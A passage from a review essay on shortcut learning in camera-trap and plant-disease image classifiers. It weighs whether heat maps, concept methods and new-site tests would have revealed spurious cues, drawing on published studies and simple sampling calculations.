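*Animal Localization in Camera-Trap Images with Complex Backgrounds*, a 2020 Purdue University study by Singh, Lindshield and colleagues, used 1,500 pictures from two cameras in Niokolo-Koba National Park in Senegal. Models trained on images from the Serengeti or the American Southwest did poorly on these pictures, though the study gives no accuracy figures for this. Grad-CAM then showed that the models were responding to dense vegetation instead of the animals.

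The maps suggested a plausible reason for the failure, but they do not show what the models had relied on in their original training images, and neither do the PlantDoc heat maps of Ho-Lam and Nguyen. The Senegalese pictures also contained harsh changes of light and largely different species, which could have lowered accuracy.

The maps gave Singh and colleagues a reason to work on locating the animals. Their method compares a stack of pictures from the same camera and separates what stays the same from what changes. With 15 animal pictures in the stack, the area it picked out overlapped the hand-drawn boxes by 54.6% on average. Adding five empty frames taken in similar light raised the average overlap to 65.2%. They left the question of whether this would improve species identification to later work.

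### Cases from 2026

Recent studies in ecology and agriculture mostly use heat maps as a routine check or to understand errors that are already visible. In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) examined a model that finds harbour seals in aerial photographs. Explanations linked some of its false detections to the background and to misleading shapes, and the team used these explanations to guide data collection and retraining. For camera traps, they recommend comparing heat maps across locations, seasons and times of day. They also recommend altering the pictures to check the maps, because a map can look biologically sensible without showing what the model used.

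*A time-resolved image-environment dataset for tatsoi growth monitoring and intelligent phytoprotection benchmarking* describes classifiers that judge traits such as yellowing in tatsoi, a leafy vegetable. Here too, errors prompted the closer look. In some misclassified pictures, the highlighted area of the heat map extended from the crop to the soil and the plant tags. The tags are suspect because they could reveal which plant or treatment a picture shows. But the study presents the maps only as qualitative evidence, and highlighted tags in a few misclassified pictures do not establish that the classifiers had learned to use them.

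*Deep Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Infrared-Thermography-Based CMT-Status Classification*, a study of dairy cows on Egyptian farms, provides the most detailed measurement. It used models to detect signs of mastitis, an infection of the udder, in thermal images. The researchers took the strongest 20% of the heat-map values in each of 976 images and found that, on average, 42.9% of this area was outside the udder. The models also gave some healthy cows mastitis probabilities of 0.81 to 0.92. The researchers call this a possible threat to validity because the background may be linked to how the images were taken. If so, the measured accuracy could be too optimistic.

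The 42.9% is hard to judge without knowing how much of each picture the udder fills. If it filled 57%, heat scattered at random would give about the same result. Replacing each background with one from a picture of a cow with the opposite diagnosis would show more directly whether the models relied on the background.

Heat maps can also provide evidence that a model did not rely on a spurious cue. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a classifier for diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, trained on leaves photographed against a uniform background. Its developers knew that a model could score well on such pictures by using the background, so they checked with heat maps. The strongest heat always fell on the leaf, usually on diseased tissue, and they call this direct evidence that the model had not learned a background shortcut. The maps do count against heavy reliance on the background, but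 they give little evidence about whether the model used the light or colour cast on the leaf itself.

*FedXCrop* (2026) notes that most explanation studies of plant disease models rely on qualitative inspection. Molhi and colleagues similarly complain that heat-map studies do not measure whether a model can classify an image from the background alone.

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, found a shortcut without heat maps and then tested its cause by retraining. The models drew boxes around signs of six grape diseases. Five versions, differing in size, design or image resolution, had almost the same test scores, and there was no sign of a problem in those scores. Wang then ran a model on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, so any grape disease it detected was an error. It drew 12,221 boxes and labelled 65.7% of them as mosaic virus disease, although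 that disease accounted for 4.9% of the boxes in the training data.

Annotators had usually drawn the mosaic virus boxes around whole leaves and the other boxes around individual lesions or patches. Wang suspected that this inconsistency caused the shortcut. Retraining with smaller mosaic virus boxes cut the false detections on other crops by 66%. It also lowered the model's score for mosaic virus on the ordinary test from 0.76 to 0.46, so part of its earlier success had depended on the large boxes.

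Wang next set criteria for success, then tried to create the same shortcut in another class by enlarging the black rot boxes to cover whole leaves. The retrained model drew no false black rot boxes on the other crops, and mosaic virus still accounted for half of all false detections. Large boxes had therefore strengthened an existing shortcut but were not enough to create one. Wang could not determine why the false detections were concentrated in the mosaic virus class.

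## Cues that localization misses, and false alarms

A heat map can mislead whether it highlights the leaf or animal, which suggests the model uses the right features, or the background, which suggests it relies on spurious ones. The map may be unable to show a cue, may highlight the wrong place, or may depend more on the image than on the model.

### Why a reassuring map can be wrong

The tint channel in the tiger example showed that a heat map cannot separate two features in the same place. Blur and sharpness can also appear as cues on the object itself. Noyan's blur scores suggest this for leaves, and cues on the animal may explain part of the accuracy gap that remains after cropping in camera-trap models. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that most heat-map analyses assume that people can see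 the shortcut.

Grad-CAM can also put heat in the wrong place. A 3-by-3 filter covers one cell on each side of its own position, so after five such layers each cell depends on an 11-by-11 area. Layers that shrink the grid widen that area further. But Grad-CAM colours only the patch directly under each cell, so heat at the edge of a leaf may come from the background paper beside it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that, in the worst case, a heat map can give no heat to the pixel responsible for the prediction. *FAME* (2026) describes a related effect in face-recognition networks. Grid cells in a shallow network mostly used information from fixed areas beneath them, but in two deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid used information from the centre of the face.

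Heatmaps can even highlight parts of an image that the model cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and maps of the Grad-CAM family still highlighted that part. Averaging the gradients over the whole grid can cause this, as it did for the palm in the tiger example.

Some saliency maps depend mostly on the picture rather than on what the network has learned. To detect this, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and comparing the new maps with the originals. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a map that barely changes must come mostly from edges and textures in the picture. According to *FedXCrop*, some methods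 produced nearly identical maps for trained and random networks.

*FedXCrop* applied the check to a PlantVillage classifier, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. The table shows how closely the new maps matched the originals, where 1 means both maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Weights replaced with random numbers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
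| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Final classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Its maps stayed much the same even after the network had lost the layers that turn features into a diagnosis. Grad-CAM did better, but passing this check does not rule out a shortcut, because the maps of a network that relies on grey paper will also change when its weights become random.

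### Planting a cue and then looking for it

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, added vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

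To confirm that a model relied on the planted cue, they calculated a *spurious score*:

score = P( f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for an image x without the cue, and j is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", the class that had the tag in training. If adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

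The researchers therefore knew the right answer before they looked at any explanation. But the thresholds exclude models that rely only partly on a cue, as the sugar beet network seems to have done, and such models are probably harder to diagnose.

The researchers then compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. Their three measures answer different questions:

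- The *known-cue measure* compares the shortcut model's map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the map shows the cue.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the maps of a shortcut model and a normal model for images without the cue. A high value means that someone who saw only such images would get no warning.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps for images with the cue. A high value means that the maps look alike whether or not the model relies on it.

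These are the results for hand X-rays with SmoothGrad and with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network:

| Measure | Better if | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | High | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
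| False alarm | Low | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they failed on blur even though the researchers knew what to look for. This case was not particularly hard, because the blur affected only the background and the ideal map therefore had a definite region to highlight, which it would not have if the whole picture were blurred. The size of the failure is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur under a label that the paper does not define.

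The results for images without the cue are harder to interpret. SmoothGrad's 0.39 counts as weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps gave no warning, and a developer with only one model would have no other maps to compare. Two normal models trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, but the paper does not report how different, so there is no baseline for the 0.39.

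They also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept from example pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied examples, but it detected blur poorly even with examples. It may therefore miss the kind of cue that heat maps show badly. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not tell from the scores that anything was wrong.

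A related method, ACE, does not need a person to name the concepts, because it cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones. In a small test, the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Newer software may outline a tag more reliably, but a colour cast has no outline. This also limits ConEx and SEG-MIL-CBM.

### Heat on a tag that the model ignored

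A map that highlights the tag is useful evidence of a shortcut only if maps highlight the tag less when the model ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared normal models' maps with the ideal map for a shortcut model, which highlights only the tag. For dog pictures with a tag, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to this ideal when the model ignored the tag and 0.71 when it relied on it. For SmoothGrad, the figures were 0.73 and 0.76. A highlighted tag was therefore almost useless as evidence of a shortcut.

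Part of that similarity may come from blank areas, since an ideal map of a small tag is mostly empty. But a tag also has sharp edges, which any method that partly follows the structure of the picture would highlight. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, because its scores for normal models did not indicate that those models relied on the planted cues.

Grad-CAM can also raise false alarms because its heatmaps are coarse. In *FedXCrop*, the grid has only 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. In the six sampled pictures with the smallest share of heat on the leaf, that share was only 29% to 44%, averaged over Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Five of the six showed a small or narrow leaf, and the coarse grid had spread heat into the background around it. This could easily be mistaken for reliance on the background. Distant animals in camera-trap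 pictures are likely to cause the same problem.

Automated searches for odd behaviour also raise false alarms. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that an unusual explanation may reflect valid reasoning that the model rarely uses. A rare symptom can look as suspicious as a hospital tag, so an expert often has to decide whether the feature is valid or spurious.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

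Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

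| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. TCAV probably helped because it scores a named concept, so participants who already suspected tags did not have to find them in a picture.

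Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut model. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their caution was not a response to the shortcut.

The experiments included neither Grad-CAM, which is common in plant disease papers, nor the newer methods that extract concepts with sparse autoencoders or get them from language models. The results are strong evidence against relying on the tested methods to find an unsuspected cue, but they do not show how well the newer methods would do.

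### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain the evidence even if people cannot see it. They also criticized the similarity measures. When they replaced heat maps with pure noise, the known-cue measure was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images, so the values evidently depend on the images and the method of calculation.

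Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. The score is the share of these it classified correctly, so 0.5 means the explanations contained no usable information.

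The images came from two collections of simple shapes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table shows the scores.

| Explanation | Collection | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | dSprites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Heat map | 3dshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
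| Influential training images | 3dshapes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | dSprites | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Extracted concepts | 3dshapes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The noise scores matter most here because noise has no location. The classifier could still usually detect from a heat map whether the model relied on noise. In 3dshapes, it was correct 98% of the time on pictures that had no noise and belonged to unrelated classes, even though a person could see nothing wrong in the map.

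This result does not show that the method can detect unknown cues. The classifier was trained on 140 models whose status was known, half of which relied on the cue it was meant to detect. A plant scientist with one suspect network has no such collection, and anyone who could build one would already know what to test. The classifier's output also indicates only that a model resembles the shortcut models, without identifying the cue. But the result does suggest that the 2022 participants failed partly because the evidence was in a form that people cannot read.

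### Newer methods and newer user studies

Recent methods try to extract more of that evidence automatically. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a model's internal activity into concepts, without needing the cue specified in advance, and then calculates how each concept would change if the model corrected a mistake. If the model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, a small correction would tend to increase the activity of its "water" concept. If it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction would tend to reduce that activity. Concepts for the bird should change much less consistently in one direction, so the pattern marks "water" as a possible spurious cue.

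Suppressing the suspect concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-classified groups in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The main reported improvement does not cover the third benchmark, Colored MNIST, which links the colour of handwritten digits to their labels and is the closest of the three to a tint on an animal. The method also requires the model to make mistakes. It would make some on the ten bobcats at camera A in the invented project, but a cue that always accompanied its label would not cause any.

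Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations for a class and let people review them. In recordings where the researchers controlled the correlations, the method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. Laughter is a separate event from applause, just as a palm is a separate object from the tiger beside it. The tone of a particular microphone would be more like capture bias, and probably harder to find.

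Achara and colleagues instead rank image regions by their heat across a whole dataset, then compare the rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute itself. If the attribute were the camera's identity, this could show which parts of the scene reveal it. Developers must already have recorded the attribute, though. This is easy for a camera number, but they are much less likely to have recorded the light on a leaf.

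These methods require less guesswork than those tested in 2022, and they have succeeded on deliberately added or well-known cues. That is progress, but it doesn't show that they can find an unsuspected colour cast in plant or wildlife pictures.

People must also recognize a suspicious concept when they see one. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI system that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. To explain each answer, the study showed participants five other pictures that supposedly activated the system in the same way. The system was apparently using the background if all five had the same background as the original, but not if the backgrounds varied.

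Participants rated the system from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the person's distance from the track stayed the same in the five pictures and 48.5 when it varied, which makes sense because distance affects the danger. The average was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty participants had no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred the same one and 5 preferred varied ones.

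When distance varied, participants rated the system higher if the background stayed the same. But varied distance with a constant background is what a shortcut would look like, with the system using the scenery instead of the distance. The instructions had warned participants that overly similar pictures could mean the system would fail elsewhere.

The participants were novices, and specialists might do better. Miao and colleagues did notice the repeated scenery among their reedbuck patches, but they were already looking for possible biases. Müller and Klausing also cite earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people find biases. Participants in those studies mostly saw a single isolated feature, such as a watermark, which is much easier to spot than a background that recurs behind different people.

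A poor explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a user study in which participants who saw maps containing no information about the classifier were worse at predicting its answers than participants who saw no explanation.

### How plant disease studies read their maps

In *Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning based plant stress phenotyping*, Nagasubramanian, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared seven heat-map methods on a classifier for soybean leaves. The classifier was trained on 14,915 images taken under controlled conditions and classified 95.05% of the test images correctly. A plant pathologist judged whether the highlighted areas matched the symptoms a specialist would look for.

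The maps usually highlighted the affected area when the disease caused small, distinct spots. For iron deficiency, which yellows much of the leaf, they often highlighted only part of the affected area or the edge of the leaf. Among 90 randomly chosen images, the researchers found six whose maps suggested a spurious cue. Five of the six showed frogeye leaf spot.

They say the network used spurious correlations in those six cases, but they did not alter the pictures to check. Some may be false alarms, because a leaf's edge has strong colour contrast, and some of the methods they compared, such as SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, may highlight it even when the network doesn't rely on it. Still, the cases are concentrated in one disease, which is a good reason to look more closely at its images.

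Some maps in the comparison also highlighted the right symptoms in images that the network misclassified. Bacterial blight and bacterial pustule look so similar that even specialists confuse them, so a network can use the right spots and still give the wrong answer. Nagasubramanian and colleagues recommend using heat maps to generate hypotheses for further testing.

Recent papers often make stronger claims. *AgroVisNet* (September 2026), for example, claims direct evidence against a background shortcut, but the network's design weakens that claim. At several stages, the network multiplies each channel by a number calculated from the whole picture, so every cell over the leaf can carry information about the background. A heatmap that highlights the leaf therefore cannot show that the information came from the leaf.

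The developers also ran two pixel tests on their maps, which together gave the maps only weak support. In the first, they removed the highlighted pixels first and measured how quickly the model lost confidence. If the maps had identified the most important pixels, confidence should have dropped faster than with random removal, but it dropped more slowly (the average remaining confidence was 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM, and 0.225 for random removal). They explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of useful texture remains after the hottest region is removed. That is plausible, since random removal damages the texture everywhere. In the second test, restoring the highlighted pixels first brought confidence back slightly faster than restoring random ones (0.932 and 0.925 versus 0.902).

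The model's accuracy fell from 99.57% on the unaltered test pictures to 90.21% with the mildest brightening and 23.85% with the strongest. The strongest darkening reduced it to 23.21%. Accuracy can therefore depend heavily on lighting even when the heatmap highlights the leaf. This does not prove that the model had learned a lighting shortcut, because a model that correctly uses the yellowing of a leaf could also fail when the leaf's colours change.

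*FedXCrop*, from November 2026, is more cautious. It warns that a plausible map may not reflect what a model uses, and it compares its maps with chance. The leaf filled 60.1% of the average picture and received 77.7% of the Grad-CAM heat in the model trained on all the images together. The background received 22.3% of the heat on 39.9% of the area, or about 43% as much per pixel as the leaf.

Diseased tissue, roughly estimated from its colour, covered 15.6% of the picture and received 21.7% of the Grad-CAM heat. SmoothGrad's hottest point was on a lesion in 62% of the diseased leaves, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. The higher figure may not reflect what the network learned, because SmoothGrad is the method that partly failed the random-weights check. Lesions stand out from healthy tissue, so a map that follows contrast would find them even if the network had not learned to use them.

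*FedXCrop* nevertheless concludes that its maps support the claim that the models attend to the leaf rather than the background. Its figures show that the leaf received more heat than expected from its area, but not that the models ignored the background. The stronger inference in *AgroVisNet* does not hold, although the warning does. To test whether the *AgroVisNet* model relies on lighting, one could brighten leaf images and check whether it tends to give them the labels of diseases photographed in brighter sessions.

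## Whether localization would have warned earlier

Tests on new images exposed the problem in the PlantVillage and American Southwest camera-trap models before anyone published an explanation of those models. The explanation came first for the Gorongosa mammals and the sugar beet discs, but neither team had tested its model on images from elsewhere. Whether localization could have exposed the problem earlier for PlantVillage and the Southwest camera traps depends on which tools existed at the time and what they would have shown.

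### Tools and findings by date

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* introduced CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, in December 2015. CAM requires a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the whole image and passes those averages directly to the output layer.

*Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME in February 2016. LIME hides different combinations of regions in a picture, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each region a weight. It works on any classifier, even one whose internal weights are secret. In the paper's experiments, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers generalized better. That suggests explanations can warn of failures on new data, although comparing two models is easier than judging one alone.

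The table lists these dates beside the main findings. It includes *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease* (Toda and Okura, 2019), which studied heat maps for PlantVillage.

| Date | Tool or finding |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tool: CAM |
| February 2016 | Tool: LIME |
| April 2016 | Finding: PlantVillage accuracy drops from 99.35% to 31.4% on online images |
| October 2016 | Tool: Grad-CAM |
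| November 2017 | Tool: TCAV |
| July 2018 | Finding: errors more than double at new camera sites |
| October 2018 | Finding: first version of the Gorongosa study, with its ranking of neurons |
| March 2019 | Finding: heat maps highlight the background in misclassified PlantVillage images |
| 2020 | Finding: heat maps highlight the agar around sugar beet discs |
| June 2022 | Finding: eight border pixels predict the PlantVillage class 49.0% of the time |

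Even in the original Grad-CAM paper, a weak test score came before the explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. They report that it reached only 82% accuracy on test images, and then use heat maps to show that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It had classified several female doctors as nurses. They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training data.

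### PlantVillage: an early warning with little effect

Mohanty and colleagues already reported the drop to 31.4% in their first preprint, six months before Grad-CAM. They could have made heat maps with CAM, because their best network, GoogLeNet, ended with the averaging step that CAM needs. But the test on new images also took little work. They downloaded candidate pictures automatically from Bing's image search, and one of the three authors checked them by eye.

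Their other checks, which used only PlantVillage images, were reassuring. A network trained on 20% of the collection and tested on the other 80% reached 98.21% accuracy. They took this as evidence against overfitting, or learning details of the training images that do not carry over to other images. But a network that relied on the paper or the light would also have passed this test.

Toda and Okura produced their heat maps three years later. For three leaves, each with a different disease, the best maps highlighted the lesions. At the last layer, Grad-CAM highlighted the leaf broadly, and it picked out the lesions only at earlier layers. Toda and Okura therefore recommend trying each layer and choosing the most suitable. This makes the maps sharper, but choosing the layer that best highlights lesions also makes a reassuring map more likely.

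Toda and Okura's maps of misclassified images were less reassuring, because they tended to highlight the background and the outline of the leaf. The researchers suggested that the background or leaf shape might have resembled that of the wrong class, and noted that such maps can reveal bias in a dataset.

Toda and Okura also looked for the visual features behind a diagnosis of tomato early blight. They calculated each channel's contribution to the disease's score by multiplying the channel's average value by its weight for that disease, then averaged the contributions over 200 images. For each of the channels that contributed most, they adjusted random noise until the channel responded strongly. The resulting pictures contained the yellows and browns of the lesions, but also smooth purple and blue areas that they attributed to the background.

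This was a concept-based hint of the background problem three years before Noyan measured it. It wasn't proof, because an artificial picture does not show how much the real paper affected a diagnosis. Toda and Okura could have checked by changing the paper colour in the early blight images. In their abstract, they instead emphasize that the network captured lesion colours and textures, much as a human diagnostician would.

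So localization did not give the first warning for PlantVillage, but it did suggest a cause that the drop in accuracy could not identify.

### Camera traps: tools available, but no record of their use

Grad-CAM had been public for 21 months when Beery and colleagues published their results from new sites. They reviewed earlier studies of camera-trap classifiers, including one that reported 94.9% accuracy on Serengeti images, and found that none had reported results at unseen locations. Researchers could therefore have used Grad-CAM's heat maps on these models before anyone tested them at new sites.

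It is less clear that the heat maps would have raised concern. At Gorongosa, they were mostly reassuring, and Miao and colleagues found the palms only by ranking neurons across many photographs of each species. That method needed no new photographs, so someone could have applied it to the earlier models too.

### Which checks gave a warning?

In the table below, a "warning" is a result that should have made a careful developer investigate further, even if it did not prove that the model relied on a spurious feature. "Observed" means someone ran the check on a model from that case, "inferred" means other evidence suggests the result, and "unknown" means the evidence is too weak to infer a result.

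| Case | Random-split test | New-site test | Masking test | Heat map | Concept method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | No warning (observed) | Warning (observed) | Unknown | Partial warning (observed) | Partial warning (observed) |
| American Southwest cameras | No warning (inferred) | Warning (observed) | Unknown | Unknown | Warning (inferred) |
| Gorongosa porcupines | No warning (observed) | Unknown | Unknown | No warning (observed) | Warning (observed) |
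| Sugar beet discs | Warning (observed) | Warning (inferred) | Warning (observed) | Warning (observed) | Unknown |
| Grape diseases | No warning (observed) | Warning (observed) | Unknown | No warning (inferred) | Unknown |

The two partial warnings for PlantVillage come from Toda and Okura's network, not from the networks whose accuracy dropped in 2016. The masking result is unknown because Molhi and colleagues report it only for a network they had trained to ignore the background.

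A random split of the American Southwest data would have been even easier than the test on alternate days at known sites, so it would not have given a warning. It is less certain that a concept method would have given one. The Gorongosa ranking picked out scenery from a single camera, and the American Southwest training data came from only ten cameras, so a similar ranking would probably have found site cues.

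The 99% score first made the sugar beet team suspicious. Testing the network on farm images would probably have warned them too, since its accuracy fell when they replaced the agar in the pictures. In the grape study, the suspected cause was that mosaic virus boxes were drawn around whole leaves, so a heatmap highlighting a whole leaf would probably have looked normal.

### The cost of looking at heat maps

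Suppose that a spurious feature determines the answer in 5% of images, and that a developer inspects n heat maps chosen at random. The chance of including at least one affected image is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 64% for 20 maps and 95% for 59.

These figures assume that the map shows the cue and that the developer recognizes it. If both happen for only half of the affected images, 20 maps give a 40% chance of finding the cue, and a 95% chance requires 119 maps. The developer can also easily dismiss a single odd map as a false alarm, and even 59 maps have only a 57% chance of including three or more affected images.

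Some recent studies inspect far fewer images. *PlantaNet and PlantaNetLite*, from April 2026, used one correctly classified test image per class. One image could be enough to find a cue that affects nearly every image of a class, but it has only a 5% chance of showing a cue that affects one image in twenty. This selection also leaves out misclassified images, where Toda and Okura saw heatmaps highlight the background.

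*LeafXNet*, from October 2026, describes a more thorough inspection. A horticultural scientist assessed maps from three methods for 300 leaf images, 25 from each class. A sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one image with a cue that affects 5% of its class. But assessing all 900 maps would take seven and a half hours at half a minute each. Computing the maps usually takes less time, at least for Grad-CAM.

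### The cost of testing elsewhere

In the American Southwest, the whole-image classifier's error rose by 22 percentage points, from 19% at known sites to 41% at new ones. For a test of n independent images with error rate p, the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With an error rate of 0.41 on 100 images, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The 22-point rise is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

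A larger drop can be detected with even fewer images. PlantVillage accuracy fell by 68 points, and with only 20 independent images the standard error would have been about 10 points. For PlantVillage, 20 labelled images from another source would have given a much more reliable warning than 20 heat maps.

Pictures from one camera are not independent, however, because they have the same scenery, light and often the same animals. A common correction multiplies the standard error by

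√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per site and ρ is the correlation between results at the same site. The table uses an illustrative value of ρ = 0.3.

| Sites | Images per site | Standard error (points) | Size of a 22-point rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

A hundred images from one new site would reveal little about new sites in general. Taking ten times as many images at ten sites barely helps, while spreading 100 images over 50 sites helps a lot. A wildlife project with many cameras can leave some out of training and test the model on their images, without taking any new pictures.

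Plant researchers often have to collect new images. *From laboratory to field* describes gathering field images as slow and expensive because it takes much expert labour, and images of uncommon diseases are particularly hard to find. Downloading an existing collection is cheaper, but its images may not be new. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* found that 92% of the images in its outside maize collection (3,852 of 4,188) were copied from PlantVillage. The other 336 all showed diseased leaves, so they could not be used to test whether the classifier would call healthy leaves diseased.

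### When only some checks are possible

If all the images come from one place, there is no new site to test the model on. The sugar beet team was in roughly this position because all its discs came from a single experiment, so it had to examine or alter its existing images. Miao and colleagues had images from more than one camera and could have held back those from some cameras for testing.

Someone without access to a model's weights can still use new-site tests, masking tests and LIME.

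A developer may also lack an expert who can judge whether a feature is valid. Heat maps and concepts are then hard to interpret, since a non-specialist may not know whether palms are a legitimate clue to a porcupine. Testing at a new site doesn't require that judgment to show whether accuracy holds, although somebody must still label the images. The grape study avoided this labeling by using pictures of other crops.

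Some cues are not in the image. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) examined collections that pair photographs with sensor readings. In one collection's published split, 91.9% of the test images had exactly the same series of readings as some training image. A classifier that used only the time of recording matched the score of a published model that combined images with readings. Checking how the data were split revealed the problem, which a heat map of the leaf could not have shown.

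### What researchers adopted

Camera-trap researchers quickly adopted new-site tests. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tested models on new cameras in a new region with a partly different set of species. The contest organizers set the split, so every entrant faced this harder test. Researchers continue the practice outside contests, as in Santamaria and colleagues' comparison of African and American images.

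Plant disease research has changed less. In *A systematic review of deep learning techniques for plant disease*, Molhi and colleagues report that 67 of 160 articles from 2020 to 2024 (42%) used PlantVillage. Some of the 67 may also have tested on other collections, so this figure does not show how many relied on a random split alone.

Testing within one collection still appears to be common. Nalwanga and colleagues write that earlier work typically trained and tested models on the same collection. *Leveraging deep learning for plant disease identification* (2025) lists several PlantVillage studies that used 80% of the images for training and kept the rest for validation or testing. *Research on the intelligent detection model of plant diseases based on MamSwinNet* (October 2025) randomly divided PlantVillage, PlantDoc and a cotton collection in the ratio 8:1:1, repeated each experiment five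 times and reported the median. Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot reveal a cue that runs through the whole collection.

The problem is now well known. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) identifies heavy reliance on laboratory images as a major obstacle to using these models on farms. It also notes that most earlier reviews focused more on model design than on the data.

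Heat maps are now common in these studies, but they often serve as reassurance. *TomaNet-6H*, from October 2026, presents its maps as qualitative evidence that a tomato classifier relies on symptoms rather than the background, though it cautions that they are not definitive proof. Ho-Lam and Nguyen measured a drop in accuracy on PlantDoc, then used heat maps to explain it.

In *A MobileNet-enhanced diagnostic framework for accurate tomato leaf disease identification*, published on October 30, Bakheet, Almudayfir and Farag (2026) reported 95.76% accuracy on PlantVillage tomato leaves. They kept 15% of the images for testing, with each class in the same proportion as in the full set, and added Grad-CAM maps. They concluded that the model was well suited to real-world agriculture. They rotated, flipped, shifted, zoomed and brightened the training pictures to discourage the model from memorizing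 the background, but none of these changes puts a leaf with one disease on a background from photos of another disease.

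## Finding misgeneralization that has no place in an image

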